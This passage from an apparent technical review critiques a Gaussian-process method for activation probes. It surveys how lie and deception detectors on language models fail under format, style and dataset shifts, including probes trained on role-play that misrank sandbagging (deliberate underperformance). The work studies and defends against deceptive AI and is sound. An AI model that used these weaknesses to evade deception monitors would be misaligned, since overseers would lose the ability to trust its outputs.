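- the disagreement among an ensemble of linear probes.

GPP was not always the best method, but it was on par with the best rival on every task. This held across different networks and numbers of labels, even though GPP's main purpose is something else.

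However, noise is an easy test. Two independent random pixels differ on average by a third of the full brightness range, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually much more alike. A program that measured the difference between neighbouring pixels could separate noise from photographs without a neural network. ResNet-50 also averages its final features over all positions in the image, so two noise images probably have almost the same activation at that layer. A detector then only has to separate one small cluster from the photographs.

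Wang and colleagues report results only for noise. The ten ImageNet pairs could provide a harder test. Each pair leaves out four of the six animal groups, so one could test a probe trained on dogs and cats on snakes, fish, lizards and birds. Testing it on foxes would be harder still.

AUROC also doesn't help a user decide which value of V(a) should trigger a warning. The right value depends on how similar familiar inputs are to one another.

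### Where the variance is misleading

The cosine kernel barely depends on the length of an activation. Suppose a labelled activation has length 25 and a new one points in the same direction but is ten times as long. Their similarity is 0.999, and after one positive label V(a) is 1.37 at both. If strange inputs produce unusually long activations, GPP will miss the difference in length, whereas an RBF kernel on unnormalised activations would detect it.

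The opposite error, high variance on familiar inputs, is likely when labels are few. Ten labelled activations span at most ten directions, and a new input of the same kind usually has a large part outside them. The table assumes five positive and five negative labels, and that all familiar inputs are equally similar to one another:

| Similarity between familiar inputs | V(a) at a new familiar input |
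|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 |
| 0.3 | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 2.40, half the variance of an unrelated input, the probe would flag every familiar input in the first three rows. The last row resembles uncentred language-model activations, which share a large common vector. Familiar inputs have low variance in that row, but so does any other text that shares the vector. A noise image may be easy to detect partly because it lacks whatever photographs have in common.

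Unlabelled activations could help with this. A developer with ten labels may have thousands of unlabelled inputs of the same kind, and can use their activations to fit a Mahalanobis distance or to see what values of V(a) are normal. Wang and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector only to the probe's few labelled examples, so their comparison doesn't show how it performs with many unlabelled ones.

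The network can also discard what makes an input strange. In the 3D Shapes experiments, one network had learned to classify only colours, and probes predicted shape poorly from its activations. A new shape in familiar colours might produce almost the same activation in that network as a familiar shape. The variance would then be low, and any other detector that used the same layer would have the same problem. An earlier layer might preserve the difference.

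A probe can be right even when its posterior variance is high. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, for example, still ranked inputs well on new datasets, so a detector that flagged all unfamiliar inputs would have sent many correct predictions for review.

### When two features coincide in the training data

The most serious failure occurs when the probe learns a different feature from the one its developer intended. Suppose a developer wants a probe for honesty, but all the honest statements in the training set are formal and all the lies are casual. Suppose also that style accounts for 48% of the squared length of each centred activation, honesty for 2%, and content that is unrelated between statements for the other 50%. A formal truth then has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 with another formal truth and 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46 with a formal lie.

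The table shows what GPP gives for new statements under its usual settings:

| Labelled examples | Probability that a formal truth is honest | Probability that a formal lie is honest | V(a) at the formal lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 formal truths, 5 casual lies | 0.993 | 0.987 | 3.06 |
| 500 formal truths, 500 casual lies | 0.998 | 0.995 | 2.77 |
| 5 of each combination of style and honesty | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.65 |

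With ten labels, the probe is almost certain that the formal lie is honest. Its variance is 3.06 for the lie, compared with 2.74 for a typical formal truth and 4.80 for an unrelated statement. The small increase over the formal truth is the only sign that the labeled examples don't distinguish style from honesty, and a user could easily miss it. A slightly less typical formal truth, with a similarity of 0.46 to the examples instead of 0.50, would have the same variance.

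With a hundred times as many labels of the same two kinds, the probe becomes more confident that the lie is honest, and the variance falls. Twenty labels that cover all four combinations are enough to correct the answer. The lower confidence in the last row is appropriate, because honesty is only a small part of the activation. Labelling a single formal lie lowers the probability that the next one is honest only to 0.95.

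If the test set had the same coincidence as the training set, the probe would look excellent, but on a test set of formal lies and casual truths, its AUROC would be 0. Averaging over classifiers could not help, because it never moves a predicted probability across 0.5.

A similar confusion occurs in published lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes from earlier work on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers suspected that the probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, since models are trained to be honest and a lie usually breaks that rule. To separate truthfulness from instruction-following, they asked simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the false answers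 followed the formatting instruction.

On the formatting test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.96, but it had an AUROC of 0 on another test, in which the model played a character who privately held a false belief. Even the probe with the most training data, 129,776 responses, failed the formatting test, with the lowest AUROC of all, 0.032. The same probe scored 0.906 at separating a normal assistant's true answers from false ones given in character, for example as a flat-earther, so that test alone would have suggested that the probe worked.

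The remedy used by von Klinski and colleagues resembles the last row of the table. They added training questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so that the true answer was no longer always the compliant one. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the formatting test and 0.976 on true and false answers placed after the same character prompt. The perfect score is less informative than the 0.976 because they designed the training data to remove the confusions they tested.

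They also found a sign of further confusions. When they trained one earlier probe on Gemma 4, it did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confusions but scored 0.171 on the answers that shared a character prompt. Developers can break up only the coincidences they have thought of, and GPP's variance does not identify the others.

### How far ordinary probes degrade

Probes do not always fail on new kinds of input. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained L2-penalised probes on four language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. They changed one property of the test data at a time:

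| Change from the training data | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| medical specialties absent from training | about 0.03 |
| same facts rewritten in another style | about 0.10 |
| another exam dataset, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| another exam dataset, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The styles included terse clinical notes and internet slang, which look very different from the textbook prose used in training. Yet the largest loss was on MedMCQA, another set of multiple-choice exam questions, and Mishra and colleagues found that the question format did not explain it. So people can't reliably predict how much a probe will degrade from how strange an input looks to them.

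Deception probes have proved more fragile. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed under any of several changes in the style of the text. Training on a variety of styles restored the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on unseen styles. Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data was narrow, not because they were linear.

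Results also depend on which deception dataset a probe learns from. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructed dishonesty and simple role-play, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in more realistic settings on Llama-3.3-70B. A later replication used five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a probe on each of three of the same datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but only 0.468 over the 30 transfers, in which a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another.

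The failure was most consistent for probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. Their AUROCs were 0.157 to 0.273 on the five models, so they usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse them would require labels from the new dataset. The role-play examples are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have relied on features of the format. The small models also processed text written by the 70B model, so the experiment did not test the probes on the small models' own lies.

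*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a deception probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training dataset, while the directions that transfer encode the contrast more abstractly. Restricting the probe to directions that a language model judged likely to transfer closed 78% of the gap to an ideal choice of directions on an insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging. This suggests giving such directions more variance in a GP probe's prior. GPP's cosine kernel does the opposite if activations vary most along the directions that encode surface features.

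Two larger studies concern probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to a probe, keeping the training procedure the same. They grouped seven datasets into three types: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives average AUROCs for linear probes on Qwen-3-8B after training on a different dataset:

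| Input to the probe | New dataset, same type | New dataset, different type |
|---|---|---|
| last-layer activation at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| how attention divides between the question and the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| how much activations differ between layers, plus the entropy of the output | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance from correct answers | 0.56 | 0.46 |

When the type of question changed, the Mahalanobis distance had the worst average rank of the 19 inputs that the probes used to predict errors. GPP's variance is a similar measure, so it may also predict errors poorly on new types of question. Right and wrong answers to a new type of question are probably both far from the training examples, so distance does little to separate them. The distance may still detect that a type of question is new, which the test did not measure. Srey and colleagues also found that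 small neural networks generally transferred worse than linear probes, which is a reason for caution about more flexible kernels.

The other study, by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them under increasingly large changes in the data. It used a measure that rewards a score for rejecting bad answers first: 1 is the best possible order and 0 is no better than random. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers:

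| Training data | Probe on middle-layer activations | Mahalanobis-based probe | Model's own probability, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| many datasets, but not the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| one other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| one dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

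The probe beat the probability the model assigned to its own answer only when the probe was trained on the same dataset. Using the probe for familiar inputs and the model's probability for others, based on V(a), might be sensible, though Stacey and colleagues got mixed results with hybrids that combined Mahalanobis-based probes with the model's probability. One hybrid scored 0.59 after training on many other datasets but −0.14 after training on a single dataset from the same task.

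Their analysis of the activations suggests why. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset could still predict correctness well, so the activations still contained the information. However, the relationship between the activations and correctness had changed. Posterior variance can show that an input lies in a new region, but it cannot detect a change in that relationship when the activations look familiar.

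These experiments all used non-GP methods, such as linear probes and small neural networks, so they show how large the problem is but not whether GPP's variance would help. Testing this would require training a GP probe on one dataset, evaluating it on the others and checking whether its errors are concentrated where V(a) is high. The useful comparison is between inputs with the same judged probability. If predictions of 0.95 are wrong more often at high variance than at low variance, the variance adds information that the probability lacks.

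The test would also need two simple baselines, a penalised linear probe that rejects the inputs it scores closest to 0.5 and a Mahalanobis distance fitted to unlabelled activations. The variance might flag inputs from the role-play and sandbagging sets, where the change of format should be visible in the activations. Even then, the user would learn only to ignore the probe, since V(a) does not supply the correct ranking. There is less reason to expect a warning on the formatting test of von Klinski and colleagues.

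### A Gaussian process inside a language model

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* provides the nearest recent test of GP variance on a language model. A neural network applies a fixed non-linear function to the values inside its layers, and the paper's method, GAPA, replaces this function with a GP at chosen layers. The GP's prior mean is the original function, and its artificial readings are values of that same function, so the mean never changes and the network's predictions stay the same. GAPA adds only a variance, which grows as the values move away from ones recorded earlier. It then passes this variance through the remaining layers to estimate the uncertainty of the final prediction.

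GAPA needs no labels, so it can use far more data than a probe trained on a few labels. For Llama-3.2-3B, it summarises the 12 million recorded Wikipedia vectors with cluster centres. It computes the variance for a new vector using only the nearest centres, 50 in the main version. GAPA has an RBF kernel, so unlike GPP it responds to a vector's length as well as its direction.

The test was to distinguish Wikipedia passages from passages in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, by the average uncertainty over each passage. The baseline was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities after rescaling them with a single temperature. The researchers chose that temperature on the test data, which gave the baseline an unfair advantage, but GAPA still did better with about 1,000 or more cluster centres. A Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone did no better than chance.

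This is a harder test than noise because both sources contain ordinary English. GAPA also did well with photographs. With a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, it separated those pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.953. The unmodified network's uncertainty gave 0.924. The best competing method reached 0.960 but needed far more computation.

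The language-model test still does not measure what a probe's user needs to know. According to the paper, Llama had probably seen text like OpenWebText during training, so the passages were unfamiliar only relative to the recorded Wikipedia vectors. The test also did not measure whether the model's predictions were worse on them.

A probe developer could borrow the idea of a large unlabelled record to address the problem that ten labels cover too few directions. This would not solve the problem of features that happen to occur together. If the record contained both formal truths and formal lies, the variance would be low for both, even if the probe had learned only to recognise formal style.

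## What a successful probe shows about the model

A GP probe can be accurate and have low posterior variance even if the network never uses the concept. GPP's posterior depends on the labelled activations, their labels and the settings ε and s, so low epistemic uncertainty means only that these have largely determined the probe's prediction. GPP's distribution over classifiers therefore measures the probe's confidence. Wang and colleagues also present it as a measure of what the model represents, but that does not follow from the method.

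The paper also describes aleatory uncertainty (alea) as how fuzzy a concept is to the model, but in the fuzzy-label experiment it described the labels rather than the network. GPP's alea depended on how many training labels the researchers had flipped, although the network was the same throughout.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading an answer that the network has computed. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict that label wherever the word appeared. The network can't have computed these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

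They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess its part of speech. In their view, a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation.

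*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. Whole messages rarely repeat, and a random label on one message doesn't help a probe predict the label on another, so the control label has to follow a property that many inputs share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an activation's position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict which activations will help when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each position, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another.

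GPP's uncertainty measures cannot replace this test. Suppose activations for different words are unrelated, activations for the same word have a similarity of 0.5, and the probe has one label per word. For a new occurrence of a word with a positive label, GPP gives a probability of 0.81. This probability, the episteme and the latent variance are the same whether the label came from a dictionary or was assigned at random.

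Training on few labels limits how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller training sets made part-of-speech probes more selective. Ten yes-or-no labels contain at most 10 bits of information, too little for a probe to learn the labels of thousands of words separately. If a probe trained on ten labels is accurate on many varied inputs, its accuracy must come mostly from the activations and the prior.

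### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a representation and learning the task. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the label y and the activation a, which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about y:

I(y; a) = H(y) − H(y | a) ≥ H(y) − L_test.

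H(y) is the entropy of the label, H(y | a) is the entropy that remains once the activation is known, and L_test is the probe's expected log loss on new inputs. No probe can have an L_test below H(y | a), so the probe with the lowest L_test, however complex, gives the most accurate estimate of H(y | a).

This measure increases when a probe's probabilities improve, even if its ranking stays the same. In the ten-input example from the first section, four labels were positive, so H(y) is 0.67. Probe B ranked every positive above every negative, but its log loss was 0.68, so the bound is slightly below zero and shows no information. After perfect recalibration, the same ranking would give a bound of 0.67. A GP probe with better probabilities than a linear probe could therefore show more information at the same AUROC.

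But Pimentel and colleagues also show that researchers learn little about a network from mutual information. They studied BERT, another language model from 2018, and assumed that it never gives two different sentences the same vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT. They conclude that researchers should instead define and measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

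Their own estimates show how much the amount of training data matters. For Turkish parts of speech, a probe on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, left 0.23. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because they determine the word. About 38,000 training words weren't enough for the probe to learn to extract that information. With 20 labels, the gap between the available information and what a probe extracts could be much larger.

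They also object to control tasks. The best possible solution to a control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing those that memorise badly, although knowing a language requires a lot of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, even though the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was the most selective.

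### Comparing representations by marginal likelihood

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, offer a Bayesian answer. They score each pair of a representation and a type of probe by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the probe's prior. A representation's score is its highest marginal likelihood across a chosen set of probes. Their experiments used linear probes and small neural networks with adjustable penalties, and they mention a GP probe as another option.

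By the rules of probability, the marginal likelihood can also be written as a product:

p(y₁, …, y_N) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}).

Each factor is the probability the probe assigns to the next label after learning from the earlier ones. A high score therefore means the probe learns the concept quickly from these activations, which is a reasonable definition of easy extraction.

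Suppose ten activations form two clusters of five identical vectors, and the prior says that each cluster's chance g of a positive label is independently uniform between 0 and 1. Five positive labels in one cluster have a probability of 1/6, the average of g⁵. Here are the scores for five positive and five negative labels:

| Activations and labels | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| one cluster all positive, the other all negative | 1/36 |
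| ten unrelated activations | 1/1,024 |
| one cluster with three positives, the other with two | 1/3,600 |

Mixing the labels between the clusters makes the marginal likelihood 100 times smaller. With GPP's usual settings, it also lowers the latent variance in each cluster from 0.43 to 0.13, so the probe's uncertainty about f falls even though the activations predict the labels less well. The probe's alea would rise because the labels vary within each cluster.

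Across 28 language tasks, Immer and colleagues never found random vectors scoring higher than pre-trained ones, a nonsensical result seen in some earlier probing studies. Their method usually selected a non-linear probe for tasks about words and the grammatical links between them. Even linear probes could overfit when the penalty was too weak. BERT did not always score highest. For example, fastText scored higher on every word-level task in Turkish. No representation scored much higher than random vectors on one set of yes-or-no reading questions, perhaps because averaging over all the words in a passage had removed the useful information.

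Given a set of probes and priors, the marginal likelihood thus provides a criterion for choosing a probe's complexity and comparing representations. It does not identify which feature the probe has learned. Immer and colleagues state that their method makes no assumptions about how a task should be solved. In the earlier example where honesty coincided with formal style, the marginal likelihood would be high whether the activations encoded honesty or style.

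GPP does not directly provide this score, because its formulas apply to artificial readings instead of labels. A user could add the labels one at a time and multiply the probabilities GPP gives them, but the product would depend somewhat on the order of the labels. An exact GP classifier avoids this problem, but ten labels may still be too few to separate two reasonable priors, as the earlier comparison of length-scales showed.

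### Probes and the choice of coordinates

The results of GPP also depend on a network's coordinates, which can change without affecting its behaviour. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical output scores on every input. Let h(x) and h′(x) be their final-layer activations, and Λ and Λ′ the matrices that turn these into output scores. Then Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x). If the columns of Λ′ are linearly independent, we can solve for h′:

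h′(x) = (Λ′ᵀΛ′)⁻¹ Λ′ᵀΛ h(x).

One model's activations are therefore a linear function of the other's. If the output layer has biases, the relation can also include a constant shift, which makes it affine. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should be closed under such changes, meaning that for any score one probe in the family computes from h, another computes the same score from h′.

They prove that if a non-zero family of continuous functions is closed under addition, scaling and affine changes of coordinates, and has finitely many dimensions, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a bias are the degree 1 case. In one dimension, for example, exponentials fail because stretching the coordinate by different factors c turns eˣ into e^(cx), and no finite list of functions can generate all of these. A polynomial keeps its degree when we stretch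 or shift the coordinate.

Quadratic probes can read an exclusive-or, but they need regularisation. Lee and Kondor used scores from linear probes on a subject and its verb to predict whether the two words agree in number. On the largest of their three Pythia models, a linear combination of the scores had an AUROC of 0.755, and an unrestricted quadratic had 0.872. A quadratic restricted to one product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms, reached 0.955. The unrestricted quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly, so its extra flexibility led to overfitting.

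The theorem has different consequences for the two kernels:

- The RBF kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It is unaffected by rotations and shifts, but a fixed length-scale makes it sensitive to stretching. Doubling every activation lowers a similarity of 0.37 to 0.02.
- The cosine kernel gives scores of the form (w·a + b)/√(‖a‖² + 1). These form a finite-dimensional family but are not polynomials, so the theorem implies that some affine changes produce scores outside the family. GPP's possible boundaries are still all the hyperplanes, as for a linear probe, so this affects only the confidence.

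The prior causes a bigger problem, which the theorem does not address. Even a penalised linear probe, whose family of functions is closed, favours different functions after a change of coordinates. In the earlier honesty example, with five formal truths and five casual lies, GPP gave a formal lie a 0.987 probability of being honest. A second model that stores honesty five times as strongly in its last layer, with output weights one-fifth as large in that direction, produces identical outputs. However, a GPP probe with the same ten labels gives the formal lie a probability of 0.48 on this model. The probe's answer therefore depends on more than the computation the two models share.

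However, a probe that was completely independent of the choice of coordinates could not learn from few labels. Given 20 labelled activations and two new ones in general position in 4,096 dimensions, some invertible affine map leaves the 20 where they are and moves the first new activation onto the second. A probe that ignored the choice of coordinates and used no other data would therefore give the same probability to both, and to nearly every other new activation. A few labels are useful only if the builder treats some directions as more important than others.

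If the activations are first whitened using many unlabelled examples, an affine change to them becomes a rotation, which affects neither kernel. However, the prior then no longer favours directions with high variance.

Dependence on coordinates is not a defect for someone who only wants accurate predictions from one network, and it may help if training tends to store important concepts in strong directions. It matters more for claims about what the network represents. Lee and Kondor's symmetry is also exact only at the final layer. They say it need not hold exactly at middle layers, which developers often probe.

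### Untrained networks can be read too

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can accurately read a factor, such as the hue of a wall, from an untrained network with enough random features. If the factor is a smooth enough function of the image, it equals a weighted average over all possible random features. A network with d random features samples from that average, so a linear probe can approximate the factor with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

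Reverse predictivity, a proposed second measurement, is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the factors can predict. It is high only if the factors dominate the representation. In a simulation with two factors and 1,024 features, probes read the factors perfectly from both trained and random networks. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on its weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for a random network.

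On 3D Shapes, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used to validate GPP, the two measurements came apart in a different way. The networks were DINOv3 and CLIP, two pre-trained image models, and untrained copies of each:

| Representation | Variance of the factors predicted from it | Its own variance predicted from the factors |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.96 | 0.67 |
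| CLIP, pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| raw pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

Training made almost no difference to readability, and the factors explained more of the variation in the untrained networks' activations than in the trained ones'. This is probably because colours, sizes and angles account for most of the differences between the images, and an untrained network preserves much of that variation. However, the comparison of reverse predictivity is sensitive to how the factors are coded. When Kutluozen and colleagues coded each factor as a plain number instead of treating hue as circular, the pre-trained DINOv3 scored slightly higher.

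To explain one of GPP's results, Wang and colleagues argued that the network trained only on shape and size encodes colour because it needs colour to find the object. That may be true, but the probe could also find colour because it is readable from the raw pixels. The main experiments compared three trained networks with each other, but not with an untrained one. Since GPP's kernel favours strong directions, it might learn colour from fewer labels on an untrained network than on a trained one.

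On some tasks, probes do better on trained networks than on untrained ones. In cartoon scenes with several people and animals, a probe on the pre-trained DINOv3 predicted 87% of the variance in the animals' positions, compared with 17% for the untrained version. Part of the gap came from the probe's fixed penalty, which was too strong for the untrained network's smaller activations. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained network's average over people and animals from 0.33 to 0.66, but it still trailed the trained network on the animals. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for a GP probe if the probe's prior suits both networks.

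### Readable concepts and used concepts

A concept may have no effect on a network's output even if it becomes readable only after the network is trained. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 for warm walls and −1 for cool ones, but every weight from that entry to the next layer is zero. A GP probe with enough labels would read the colour with high confidence and low variance, although deleting the entry would leave every output unchanged. GPP's formulas don't use the layers after the one it probes, so replacing those layers with random ones would not change its uncertainty.

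A probe can be highly uncertain even when the network has the concept, because the probe has too few labels or the concept needs a non-linear probe. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation.

A probe can be a useful monitor even if the network ignores the concept, as long as the probe predicts the concept correctly on the inputs that arise in use. To show that the network uses the concept, a researcher has to intervene, for example by shifting activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. Kutluozen and colleagues expect such interventions to work less well on unfamiliar inputs when the probed factors make up only a small part of the representation, but they did not test this.
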